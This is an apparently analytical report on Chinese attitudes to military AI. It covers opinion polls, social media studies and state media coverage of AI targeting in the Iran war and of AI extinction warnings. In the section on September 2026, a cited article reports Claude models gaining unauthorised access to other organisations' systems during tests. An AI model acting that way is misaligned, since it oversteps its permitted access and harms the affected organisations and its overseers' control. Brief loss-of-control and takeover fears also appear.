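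Older polls used the blunter wording. Ipsos asked Chinese respondents the same question three times between 2017 and 2020. It told them that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how they felt about using such weapons in war, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Mentioning a moral review probably encouraged moral doubts. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban, commissioned the 2020 poll, according to *killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) by Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the coalition.

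In January 2017, 47% of Chinese respondents supported using autonomous weapons, compared with 34% of Americans, and Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* listed China among the most supportive countries. Less than two years later, Chinese support had fallen to 32% and 60% were opposed, compared with 24% and 52% of Americans, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose…* (2019). Both Chinese figures were higher because far fewer Chinese respondents were unsure. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that by the end of 2020, opposition was 53% in China and 55% in the United States. Those two figures are effectively the same, since each country had about 1,000 respondents and the margin of error was 3.5 points either way. The Chinese sample was also disproportionately urban and educated, as is usual in online polls.

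Chinese support for autonomous weapons fell between 2017 and 2018, and its apparent recovery since then is better explained by a change in the survey question than by a change of opinion. In 2026, China and the United States were only 0.17 points apart on the statement that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable, which is close to what Ipsos used to ask about, but 0.67 points apart on the autonomous defence system. Chinese respondents seem to be nearly as uneasy as Americans about autonomous weapons in general, but readier to accept a particular system that sounds protective. The earlier fall in support is harder to explain, because Ipsos used the same wording in both years. Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 people in China on autonomous weapons again in autumn 2024, but its announcement, *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024),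 gives no national results.

An experiment avoids some of these wording problems because the researchers randomly assign what each person reads. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports one conducted in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It varied what people learned about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than those elsewhere, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary by the researchers' institute, Peace Research Center Prague. But information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. This is the best evidence that Chinese support is really higher, and also that it isn't unconditional, since Chinese respondents appear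 to weigh the chance of a mistake much as others do.

### How far apart the countries are

Differences between countries account for only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI, and the rest is among people in the same country. Jungherr and colleagues calculate this from the variance, a measure of spread, which is 0.079 between national averages and 1.57 among individuals within countries. The share between countries is 0.079 divided by the total of about 1.65, or 4.8%. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to a person's opinion. By a rough calculation from the American average and spread, more than a third of Americans support military AI more than the average Chinese respondent does.

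The 5% describes all nine places together, so it doesn't show how much China differs from the rest. Several of the places have nearly identical averages, while China's is at one end of the range. Chinese respondents also disagreed with one another less than Americans did.

Averages are also hard to compare because a 5 may not mean the same thing in Shanghai as in Chicago. Statisticians can check whether people in different countries whose other answers suggest the same underlying attitude give each item the same score. When Jungherr and colleagues treated all six uses as one scale, the survey failed this test. When they treated lethal and non-lethal uses as two related scales, it barely passed. The overall averages of 5.39 and 4.88 are therefore only a rough guide, and comparing the lethal uses with the non-lethal ones is safer. Small differences on single items, such as the one between Taiwan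 and China on the autonomous system, are best ignored.

Missing answers probably make the gap look smaller than it is. Of each 1,000 respondents, 903 in China rated the autonomous system, compared with 779 in the United States and 754 in Germany. Across the whole survey, people who rated none of the six uses tended to object more to lethal autonomy and to see fewer benefits in AI. If everyone had answered, the American and German averages would probably have fallen more than the Chinese one. Fear of giving the wrong answer could make the gap look larger than it is, although it didn't stop Chinese respondents from marking down the autonomous system.

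Interviewing ended on 2 March 2026, only days after the US-Israeli war on Iran began, so the survey can't show whether the war changed anyone's mind.

### Who supports military AI

Jungherr and colleagues expected support to depend on what people think of AI in general, whether they object on principle to machines that kill, and how hawkish or dovish they are, meaning how willing they are to use military force. They tested these attitudes together in a regression, which estimates how much support changes when one attitude rises by a point and the others stay the same. The regression also accounted for age, sex, education and country. They then repeated it for the autonomous defence system alone.

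| Change in support when each attitude rises by one point | All six uses | Autonomous system only |
|---|---|---|
| AI brings benefits to society | +0.45 | +0.53 |
| Hawkishness | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| AI brings risks to society | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| Confidence in the international order | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Trust in major powers | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| Lethal autonomy is wrong in principle | −0.01 | −0.13 |

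Suppose two people are alike except that one rates AI's benefits two points higher and scores one point higher on hawkishness. The regression predicts that this person's support for military AI will be 2 × 0.45 + 1 × 0.17 = 1.07 points higher, twice the difference between the Chinese and American averages.

People's opinion of AI in ordinary life predicts their opinion of military AI better than anything else in the survey. Moral objections to killer robots hardly predict opinion of the six uses as a whole, though they do help predict opinion of the autonomous system. One survey can't prove that liking AI causes people to accept it in war, since both opinions could come from a general liking for new technology.

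These numbers help to explain why China scores so high. Chinese respondents had the highest average of the nine on AI's benefits, at 5.24 against 4.55 for Americans, and multiplying this gap by 0.45 gives 0.31 points. They were also the most hawkish, at 5.27 against 4.89, which adds 0.06. With the smaller items included, the attitudes in the table account for about 0.33 of the 0.51 points between China and the United States. These estimates are rough, since the same sum for China and Germany gives 0.65, slightly more than the actual gap of 0.56. But they suggest that most of the difference comes from the optimism about AI found in other polls, and that there is no need to assume a special Chinese attitude to killing by machine. The results from Taiwan fit this explanation, since people there were much less hawkish (4.30) but nearly as positive about AI (5.00), and they supported military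 AI almost as strongly.

The measure of hawkishness is less reliable than the one for benefits. In China, the statement that scored highest was that the country should do everything in its power, including using force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states. Someone could agree with that simply because they support self-defence. Another statement, that military force is never justified, was translated into Chinese without the "never". Answers to the four statements were also less consistent with each other in China than in most of the other countries.

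Chinese respondents also had the most confidence in international rules and institutions, scoring 5.66 against 5.09 for Americans. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted that people who lacked this confidence would want military AI more, since they would expect to have to fend for themselves, but found the opposite. Chinese acceptance of military AI therefore doesn't seem to come from a lack of faith in international cooperation.

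### Why people who see more risk are more supportive

People who thought AI riskier for society were *more* supportive of its military use, the reverse of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. If two people rate AI's benefits the same and match on everything else in the table, but one rates its risks three points higher, the regression predicts that this person's support will be 0.30 points higher. The effect is small, but it is larger for the autonomous system, where one would most expect worried people to object.

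One explanation Jungherr and colleagues offer is the security dilemma, in which each country arms itself because it fears that others will. People who think AI is dangerous may still want their country to have it if an enemy does. Some American evidence supports this. In a Gallup poll covered in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% were in favour, but opinion changed once people considered that another country might be building them. Jungherr and colleagues also cite *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), which surveyed 2,500 Americans, among the research linking foreign threats to support for such weapons.

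The Chinese data offer little support for this explanation. If Chinese people wanted military AI because they feared the United States, support should have been highest among those who trusted that country least. But each extra point of trust went with 0.02 points more support, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The same survey did find that people in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. Chinese respondents in the Prague experiment also didn't appear to react more strongly to an aggressive state than to terrorists. None of this rules out the security dilemma in China, because a person can trust a rival to behave responsibly and still not want to fall behind it. Nobody seems to have asked a Chinese sample the Gallup question about a rival's weapons.

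Jungherr and colleagues also suggest that people who rate AI as high-risk may simply think it is important. Such people would expect AI to change a great deal, for better and worse, and so find it natural for armies to use it. Another possibility is that some people pick high numbers whatever the question. That would also help explain why people with more confidence in the international order were more supportive of military AI, when the researchers had predicted they would be less supportive. The survey can't separate these explanations.

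It is also uncertain whether the link between risk and support holds in China. Jungherr and colleagues describe it as relatively consistent across countries but print no figure for China. In the version of their regression that lets each country differ, the average effect is 0.11 and the variation between countries rounds to 0.00. That rounding could hide a Chinese effect close to zero or twice the average, but a strong negative effect is unlikely.

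The link concerns differences between individuals, so it can't explain why China as a whole is so supportive. Chinese respondents saw the least risk in AI of the nine, averaging 4.56. People in Taiwan saw considerably more (5.12), but their support for military AI was almost equal. There is therefore little reason to expect that Chinese people would turn against the army's use of AI if they became more afraid of AI in general. They would be more likely to do so if they lost faith in AI's benefits.

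## What Chinese social media users say about AI and AI weapons

Unlike polls, social media posts can show which dangers of AI people raise unprompted. In the studies published so far, Chinese users write about jobs, cheating, fairness and sometimes the fate of humanity, but rarely about weapons. Perhaps few of them care about military AI, but researchers have also mostly searched for terms such as "AI ethics", which fans of military hardware may never use, and the state restricts what anyone can post about the armed forces.

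### Four platforms

*Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) reports that WeChat had more than 1.2 billion monthly active users in China in 2020. Besides private messaging, WeChat has about 8.5 million public accounts, whose owners send subscribers articles, some as long as an academic paper. Scholars, journalists and companies use these accounts to promote ideas, and readers have little opportunity to argue back.

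Zhihu is a question-and-answer site similar to Quora, with 220 million registered users by 2019. Many of its users work in technology or study computer science, and men outnumber women. Most hide their names but mention their professions, so a user who claims to be an engineer may not be one.

Weibo, like X, is a platform for short, public posts, and complaints can reach millions of people through hashtags. Bilibili is a video site with a young audience, where viewers' comments scroll across the video. In one popular Bilibili video, a journalism student interviewed two young researchers from the AI company Megvii about ethics. Nobody seems to have systematically studied what Bilibili users say about AI weapons.

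### What a researcher can collect

Chinese regulators removed more than 57 million pieces of online content between July 2023 and July 2024, according to *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead* (Hope, 2025). In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law explains that AI systems scan content first and human reviewers decide the doubtful cases. His main example comes from the military parade of September 2025, when a microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of "150 years old" surged on Chinese platforms until the authorities suppressed it. One WeChat user reported that a private joke about immortality never reached a colleague. Many people censor themselves or use puns that keyword searches miss.

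Deleting posts can distort the mix of opinions that researchers see, as well as the number of posts. Suppose users write 1,000 posts about a new army robot, 700 proud and 300 critical, and moderators delete 5% of the proud posts and half of the critical ones. A researcher who collects the posts afterward will find 665 proud and 150 critical, and will report that 18% were critical instead of 30%. Nobody outside the platforms knows the real deletion rates for posts about AI weapons.

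Algorithms affect which of the surviving posts a researcher finds. Mao and Shi-Kupfer first searched for Zhihu threads through the search engine Baidu, which returned 760. When a second engine, Sogou, began to cover Zhihu, they found 363 more. Some of these threads may have been new, but a study that used only Baidu could have missed almost a third of the material.

Researchers also have a hard time knowing who is writing. The state pays some commentators to steer discussion, and Chinese users call them the "50-cent party" after the fee they supposedly earn per post. Any study that relies on profiles will count these commentators as private citizens if they pose as such.

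Criticism, especially of companies, still gets through. In 2018 Weibo users criticized Megvii over a video of a system that monitored schoolchildren's faces and emotions. The Ministry of Education then said it intended to regulate AI in schools.

### AI ethics on WeChat and Zhihu

Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched WeChat and Zhihu for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" in posts up to the end of 2020. After discarding duplicates, advertisements and plain news reports, they had 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu posts. They recorded who wrote each one, whether it stressed AI's risks or its benefits, and what it recommended.

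| | WeChat articles | Zhihu posts |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group of authors | Researchers (47.1%) | General public (65.3%) |
| Stressed risks | 27.1% | 38.7% |
| Stressed benefits | 7.1% | 19.4% |
| Neutral, or gave both sides | 37.7% | 35.5% |
| Made no assessment | 28.1% | 6.5% |
| Most discussed application | Healthcare (11.6%) | Jobs (16.4%) |
| Most common recommendation | Laws and standards (31.2%) | People should learn and adapt (28.3%) |

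On both platforms, more authors stressed risks than benefits, although polls find Chinese respondents unusually optimistic about AI. The search terms probably explain much of this difference, because people who write about AI ethics are usually worried about it. Earlier research cited by Mao and Shi-Kupfer looked at posts about AI in general and found that they mostly followed state media in stressing economic benefits. Their own study still shows that Chinese users could discuss AI's dangers openly and at length. Mao and Shi-Kupfer thought these users' anxieties resembled those researchers had found in Britain.

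Concerns for humanity itself made up 10.3% of the concerns on WeChat and 9.1% on Zhihu. This category includes both the fear that a superior AI will threaten the human race and the fear that technology will wear away compassion and human contact. Mao and Shi-Kupfer conclude that Zhihu users put more emphasis on humanity's future than WeChat authors did, but these percentages don't support this. Takeover scenarios were especially common on Zhihu before 2018. Some users who expected machines to replace humans didn't mind. One wrote in 2014 that a move from carbon-based to silicon-based life was probably the only way for civilization to survive for 100,000 years.

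Autonomous weapons accounted for 5% of the WeChat discussions, or about 20 articles, and military uses of AI were nearly absent from Zhihu. Mao and Shi-Kupfer think Zhihu users weren't interested in matters that seemed remote from their lives. That is plausible, but Zhihu also has a large community of military fans, whose discussions of drones may not mention ethics. Mao and Shi-Kupfer acknowledge that their search terms missed some discussions of particular applications. They also appear to have coded one platform each, after comparing their judgments on 20 items from both, so some differences between the platforms could be due to differences between the coders.

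### Anger and satire on Weibo

A later study, *Affective counterpublics under constraint* (Zhang, 2025), covers a wider public. It draws on 20,037 Weibo posts on AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025, a period that included new AI regulations and the launch of DeepSeek's R1 model. Software sorted the posts into topics by finding words that tend to occur together, and detected emotions using a dictionary that links words to feelings.

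Institutions wrote mainly about complying with the rules, while ordinary users complained, often with satire, outrage or anxiety, about misinformation, plagiarism and who counts as the author of a creative work. A hashtag campaign about cheating with AI drew 2.3 billion views, and Zhang argues that it contributed to national reforms on academic integrity in 2024. None of the disputes Zhang singles out concerns weapons.

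Zhang also reports that posts about "existential or justice-oriented concerns" received up to 7.3 times as much engagement as posts in line with official policy. Because the category combines survival with fairness, this is weaker evidence of a fear of extinction than it seems. The difference may also reflect who was posting. Accounts with a gold V, Weibo's badge for popular individuals, averaged 117.95 likes per post, 7.3 times the average of 16.09 for accounts with a blue V, the badge for organisations. If Zhang's figure comes from this comparison, it may mainly show that popular individuals have more devoted followers than organisations do.

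### Chinese drones before the war in Ukraine

An older study, *"Why Drones for Ordinary People?"* (Hamm and Lin, 2019), comes closer to the subject of weapons. It examined 60 Zhihu pages about drones, mapping which topics users connected and closely reading how they described drones. Users treated drones as gadgets, as a source of uncertainty and as a sign of the nation's future. Hamm and Lin call the last view techno-nationalization, meaning that people come to see a technology as a national achievement.

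Much of the discussion was about DJI, the Chinese company that leads the world in consumer drones. One employee was proud that no other Chinese company could make history as DJI had. Another user wrote sarcastically that arms dealers had always been proudest of selling to both sides, and now Islamic State and the US marines both flew DJI, so "The China dream is realized". The joke mocks national pride and suggests some discomfort with the arms trade, but it isn't about machines that choose their own targets.

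About seven of the 60 pages concerned military matters. On one, a user asked why nobody had built a drone that destroys itself in an attack, and on another, a user asked how a flying camera turns into a flying grenade. Such drones have since become common in Ukraine, so these pages reflect opinion from before most people had seen one used. Some answers may also be missing for commercial reasons, since several users complained that DJI had got critical answers about working there deleted.

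### Military enthusiasts

The people most likely to discuss AI weapons are military enthusiasts (军迷, *junmi*), hobbyists who closely follow new military equipment. In 2014 they gathered on independent forums such as Tiexue ("iron and blood"), where they traded photographs and played out imaginary wars. *Tea Leaf Nation & Foreign Policy Examine China's Military Enthusiast Websites* (Erickson, 2014) says the government probably found these forums useful for showing off Chinese weapons and perhaps for leaking information it could deny having released. Sixth Tone's *China's Booming New Toy Market* reports that Tiexue had more than 10 million users before it shut down in 2022, and that large communities have formed on Weibo, Bilibili and Zhihu.

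Officials have since become much less tolerant. According to Chinascope's *Chinese Ministry of State Security* (2024), the ministry warned enthusiasts in December 2023 and again in March 2024 that leaking details of new equipment could bring three to seven years in prison. *PLA Watch #1* (Morris and Gao, 2025) notes that PLA Daily called in January 2025 for tighter control of accounts that sensationalise military affairs.

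Ten military and state bodies backed new rules on military information online, which took effect on 1 March 2025. Hope explains that platforms must verify military-themed accounts and keep their owners' personal data. Users may not post military secrets or unpublished information, or attack the Party's absolute leadership over the army. Publicity for Xi Jinping's political and military thought is first on the list of approved content. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical cases following investigation* (2025), the internet regulator published cases against offending accounts that August. It published more in October.

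The rules Hope describes don't forbid calling an AI weapon immoral. But officials say the rules protect the army's image, so enthusiasts who could lose their accounts have good reason to praise a new robot or say nothing. This makes posts from before and after March 2025 hard to compare.

Some patriotic posts don't come from the state. The University of Michigan's *Fans, not celebrities, drive nationalism on Chinese social media* describes a study of celebrities and their fans in 2019, which found that fans' nationalism rose first and celebrities followed. But research on online nationalism is often weak. Zhang, Dumitrica and Jansz reviewed 71 studies in *Mapping Chinese Digital Nationalism* and found mostly textual analyses of single cases, and many unclear research designs.

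### Robot wolves and fireworks

Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of how Chinese social media users reacted to the PLA's combat robots, to drone swarms, or to the use of AI in Ukraine and Iran. China's September 2025 military parade included strike drones, unmanned boats and "robotic wolves" that can hunt enemy soldiers, according to Semafor's *China military parade shows off AI weaponry* (2025). By March 2026 the army was using wolves armed with missiles and grenade launchers in urban combat exercises, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *China Deploys Armed AI 'Wolf Robots' in Urban Combat Training* (2026).

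The best-documented reaction is to a ten-second video of a drone and a robot dog firing fireworks at each other, which received tens of thousands of likes. The reporter Zhang Tong found in *Drone meets robotic dog* that many viewers saw parallels with modern warfare, and one called it the first "Machine War". A like could mean delight at the spectacle or unease about where it leads. It was unclear whether either machine was autonomous or remotely controlled.

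### Science fiction as a shared reference

Chinese users often discuss AI's dangers through science fiction. The principles WeChat authors cited most were Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. Zhihu users mentioned *The Matrix*, *Upgrade* and *Black Mirror*, usually when writing about threats to humanity. Their images of AI catastrophe came largely from English-language film and television. The Fudan University philosopher Xu Yingjin argues in *阐释的偏差* ("Deviations of interpretation") that science fiction films misrepresent AI and leave the public with needless hopes or needless panic.

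The best-documented arguments about the Chinese blockbuster *The Wandering Earth 2* (2023) concerned foreign criticism and the film's treatment of women rather than loss of control, although its plot includes a computer, MOSS, that secretly helps to cause humanity's disasters. After a poor review in the New York Times, the Weibo user Gongli_22 wrote that what foreign critics feared and slandered "is exactly what we must insist on", according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese commentators hail propaganda win for blockbuster 'The Wandering Earth II'*. The China Project's *For all its acclaim, 'The Wandering Earth 2' fails its women characters* describes how other viewers objected to a hero who locks his female colleagues behind doors to protect them.

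Enthusiasts may know such stories better than most people. A partisan left-wing essay published by Chuang (2019), which gives no figures, described the first *Wandering Earth* film as bringing together young nationalists and believers in technology. Li Haochen, a 25-year-old enthusiast, told Sixth Tone that realistic science fiction and military hardware appeal to the same people because both are about technological innovation. It is unknown whether stories of rebellious machines make these people more cautious about AI weapons.

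### Pride, fear and moral objection

Pride in Chinese technology is the easiest of these feelings to document. The DJI employee is one example. Another is Echo Chen, a 30-year-old from Shanghai, who told Sixth Tone that building a toy model of a Chinese anti-ship missile made her feel empowered. But people can be proud of a drone company or a missile without wanting software to decide whom to kill.

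There is almost no evidence on whether Chinese social media users fear American AI weapons. Zhihu users discussed the US military's ban on DJI drones, but that dispute is about a Chinese product. The fear may be common, but none of these studies measured it.

Moral objections are also hard to find. They are most likely to appear in the WeChat articles on autonomous weapons, but Mao and Shi-Kupfer don't report how many of the writers objected, and they mention some who hoped AI would make weapons safer. The 2026 nine-country survey is better evidence. The average Chinese respondent agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, so the lack of objections online is a poor reason to think that Chinese users have none.

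### What a sound study would need

A good study of enthusiasts would define them before looking at their opinions, for example as accounts that had posted about military equipment every week for a year, and compare them with a random sample of other users. Researchers would search for the words enthusiasts use, such as 机器狼 ("robot wolf") and 蜂群 ("swarm"), as well as "AI ethics". They would need to save posts within minutes and check later which had disappeared, so they could estimate deletion rates for proud and critical posts separately. They would also need confidential interviews, because saved posts don't include what platforms blocked before publication or what users decided not to write.

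Two people should code every post, recording whose weapon it discusses, how much the weapon does without a human operator, and whether the writer expresses pride, fear or moral objection. A post can express all three. Comparing reactions to a Chinese robot wolf and a similar American machine would show whether people object to the machine itself or to the country that owns it. Nobody yet knows whether Chinese enthusiasts accept AI weapons more readily than American enthusiasts do, but coding an English-language forum in the same way would show this.

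## What state media tell audiences about AI danger and AI war

Chinese state media present AI in China as useful and well regulated, and the American military's use of it as reckless. They publish much less about AI in China's weapons. In July 2026 a Global Times editorial compared China's approach to AI with nuclear energy and America's with nuclear weapons. The paper's website, Huanqiu, repeated the comparison on 6 August in an article about American alarm over Chinese AI.

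### Useful at home, feared abroad

In its September 2026 item on Chinese optimism, Xinhua suggested everyday benefits and "a society accustomed to rapid change" as possible causes. Ten weeks later, Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) put the share of Australians with that belief at 65%, up from 52% in 2024. This time Xinhua named the pollster, the Lowy Institute. It added that Australians were among the most worried people in a Pew Research Center survey of more than 30 countries.

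The Australian story is a plain news report that doesn't mention China, and two items are too few to show that Xinhua seeks out stories about fear abroad. Still, someone who read both would learn that Australians are frightened and Chinese people are hopeful, but not that the average Chinese respondent in the nine-country survey agreed that unchecked AI could threaten humanity.

State media treat American claims that Chinese AI is a security risk as a pretext. On 8 August the state broadcaster CCTV listed recent American restrictions on Chinese AI and robots and argued that Washington wanted a monopoly. In June, People's Daily Online told Japanese readers that the "China AI threat" was a new version of the old "China threat". It cited a Wired report that a group called Build American AI had paid influencers to spread the idea. Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University, was less defensive.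 He told Huanqiu that China should face up to problems such as the security risks of open-source models, which anyone can download, and control them through rules and cooperation.

*Profound confusion vexes AI 'doomers'* (Edesess, 2026), a column in China Daily's Hong Kong edition, dismisses the fear of AI altogether and calls the people who hold it confused. But this is one columnist's opinion, and the defence ministry has used much more alarming language.

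### Jiang Bin's warning in two languages

On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked the ministry's spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, about reports that the Pentagon wanted American technology companies to allow unrestricted military use of their AI. The reporter added that US forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang replied that letting algorithms control life and death would erode ethics and accountability in war and might lead to loss of control. He said this could even bring about the catastrophe in *The Terminator*, the American film in which a military AI turns on humanity.

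Jiang thus linked the everyday dangers of military AI to loss of control, which PLA authors seldom do. But he didn't mention any Chinese system. He objected to AI influencing decisions about war "excessively" but didn't define the word, so the PLA could easily use a decision-support system without contradicting him.

The statement's wording changed between languages and outlets. The defence ministry published it in Chinese and English at the same time. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) carried it in English the same day, and Global Times carried it in Chinese the next day.

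| Version | Main point of the headline | *Terminator* warning | Weapons must be under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry, Chinese | People must lead; prevent loss of control | Yes | No |
| Ministry, English | Human primacy; avoid "technological runaway" | Yes | Yes |
| Xinhua, English | Human primacy | No | Yes |
| Global Times, Chinese | Oppose "absolute military hegemony" | Yes | No |

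Xinhua gave foreign readers a sober promise about weapons, while Global Times gave Chinese readers a film about killer machines and a headline about American hegemony. The Chinese text says people should take the leading role (由人主导) in military AI, a weaker requirement than keeping every relevant weapon under human control.

Beijing had earlier made the stronger promise in Chinese too. Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI* reproduces a November 2023 ministry briefing in which the spokesman Wu Qian said that such weapons must always remain under human control. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used almost the same words in April 2025, so the translator in 2026 probably added a stock phrase. The defense ministry had already published the line about the film in English, and TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical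 limits* quoted it, so Xinhua's omission of the film doesn't prove an effort to soften the message abroad.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

Chinese coverage of AI in the Iran war relies heavily on Western journalists and scholars. On 26 August, for example, CCTV reported that Japan was considering buying the Maven Smart System, the American military's targeting software, which Palantir helped develop. CCTV explained that Maven proposes targets, gives their coordinates and ranks them. It added that Anthropic's model Claude was built into Maven to make scattered data easier for analysts to use.

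The broadcaster then turned to the American strike on a primary school in Minab on 28 February, which it said killed at least 175 people, most of them children. Citing several media organisations, it reported that US forces had meant to hit a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The school had been separate from the base for ten years, but the American database was out of date, so Maven still listed the building as a target. CCTV cited unnamed analysts who called this a failure of both intelligence and AI decision-making.

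Much of this agrees with American accounts. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. It also cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible for the school strike.

How much the AI contributed is less certain. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know exactly how US forces were using Maven in Iran. On 20 September the portal China.com relayed a Bloomberg report, citing people involved in the investigation, that the military had used AI in deciding to strike the school. But in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that AI systems had largely performed as programmed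 in the war and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

CCTV's report opens by stating as fact that Maven caused heavy civilian casualties. The evidence doesn't establish this, since out-of-date records could have misled a human planner too. The rest of the report is fairer because it quotes Craig Jones, a British scholar who blames US Central Command for failing to check its intelligence.

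Other outlets used the war to criticize the United States more broadly. Hu Dingkun, writing in Science and Technology Daily on 8 July, accused Washington of turning its most advanced models into weapons. He cited reports that the National Security Agency had used Anthropic's Mythos model for cyberattacks, and that the US military had used a model from Elon Musk's xAI in operations that struck 2,000 targets in 96 hours. He contrasted this with China's 2023 call for major powers to be prudent with military AI.

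State media presented AI targeting in Iran to civilian audiences as a scandal, but the PLA Daily commentary of April 2026 treated the same war as a reason for the PLA to adopt AI faster. The two views are compatible, since a person can condemn how the Americans used AI and still want China to have it, but civilian readers mostly saw the condemnation.

### Showing power while performing responsibility

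*Showcasing power, performing responsibility* (Bächle and Liu, 2025) is the fullest study of how state media cover military AI. Bächle and Liu searched People's Daily Online and other state media for "military AI", "autonomous weapon" and "unmanned system", and read about 50 articles published between 2017 and 2024 for recurring themes. People's Daily Online republishes articles from other state outlets, including PLA Daily, so the sample mixes civilian and military journalism. Military AI was a minor subject on the site, where searches for "military AI" and "autonomous weapons" returned fewer than 20 articles a year.

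Bächle and Liu found that the coverage was cautious about military AI, increasingly so over time, and did not endorse autonomous weapons. In 2018, writers balanced AI's dangers against its promise. One article that November, shortly after Xi had urged scientists to explore the frontiers of AI, warned that too much worry could hold AI back. By 2023 and 2024, articles were mostly about unreliable weapons, harm to civilians and the lack of a treaty. Bächle and Liu suggest that real systems had made the risks more obvious, and that China, under pressure to catch up after ChatGPT, may also have wanted to look like the responsible power.

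State media also made military AI sound more or less dangerous depending on who owned it. By a rough count, at least a third of the relevant articles on People's Daily Online in 2023 and 2024 focused on the American military, often very critically. One article from August 2024 described AUKUS, the alliance of Australia, Britain and the United States, as warmongering after it tested AI-powered drones. But when South Africa, which is friendly to China, opened a military AI centre that year, an article about it was mildly encouraging and left out the risks, though Bächle and Liu acknowledge that this is only one article.

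State media almost never mentioned China's own military AI. The most explicit mentions were of AI that helps train pilots. In their coverage of the 2019 National Day parade, state media praised drones that find targets and assess damage, but called them "unmanned" and never used the term "artificial intelligence". They repeatedly stressed that China had developed all the equipment independently. The Chinese word for this, 自主, also means "autonomous", so a careless researcher searching for the term could mistake a boast about China's self-reliance for one about autonomous weapons.

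Bächle and Liu conclude that China uses AI to show off military power and deter rivals, while performing responsibility by stressing the dangers and calling for regulation. The newspaper articles they studied support the second claim much better than the first. Evidence that China shows off its military AI comes mainly from outside the sample, such as the rifle-carrying robot dog at a joint exercise with Cambodia in 2024. In the articles, China is proud of its missiles and drones but reluctant to describe its weapons as AI. The researchers accept that secrecy could explain some of this reluctance. "Performing" also suggests insincerity, which newspaper articles can't establish.

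### The extinction warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic publicly warned that AI could destroy humanity. Global Times reported this in Chinese on 10 September, under a headline about an American researcher's "doomsday warning". In the article's opening, which Cowhig (2026) translated in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, the newspaper cited an Axios report that three researchers thought uncontrolled AI could wipe out humanity within this decade. It added that the researchers did not see an imminent high-level threat, but that AI was advancing much faster than expected. The opening did not mock the researchers or accuse them of plotting against China.

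The tone changed two days later, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow frontier development. On 13 September a Global Times commentary called his proposal a "Cold War script". According to the commentary, Amodei wanted to deny China advanced chips, stop Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs and prevent the theft of models, and only then negotiate a conditional joint slowdown. The commentary called this hypocritical and short-sighted. But it acknowledged that AI's rapid progress had brought security risks and a danger of loss of control, which it called a problem for all humanity. It argued that shutting China out would make loss of control more likely.

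The paper's English edition covered the same dispute on 14 September, with much more detail about the danger. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026) described four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A subheading warned that a "winner" of the AI race could not escape the risks. The English article was more conciliatory and less scornful than the Chinese one, but both accepted that the risks were real. One was a news report and the other a commentary, so language may not explain the difference.

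That day a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, presented China as rebuffing Silicon Valley's fears that AI would destroy humanity. But in Global Times' account, Guo was responding to Amodei's insistence that American companies keep their lead over China. "Fear-mongering" could therefore have meant stirring up fear of China, as it does in the headline, or fear of AI, or both. The remark is not clear evidence that China officially denies AI could cause a catastrophe.

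An article posted by Fudan University had earlier praised Anthropic's "principled stance" in its dispute with the Pentagon, and quoted a scholar who considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous weapons. This admiring portrayal of Anthropic resisting the American military contrasts with the sinister one it received when it proposed to hold China back. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Fudan article isn't clearly state media.

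Global Times made Amodei's views on China the main story, but many other Chinese publishers left out what Western writers said about China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* studied Chinese coverage of four Western essays on AI's dangers. US-China competition was a central theme of all four, but only 43% of the Chinese sources mentioned it, usually in passing. For one of the essays, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, the figure was 18%. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Readers of such versions learn about the danger of AI but not that the author also fears their government. These choices could come from censors, cautious editors or the writers themselves.

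### How Americans describe Chinese military AI

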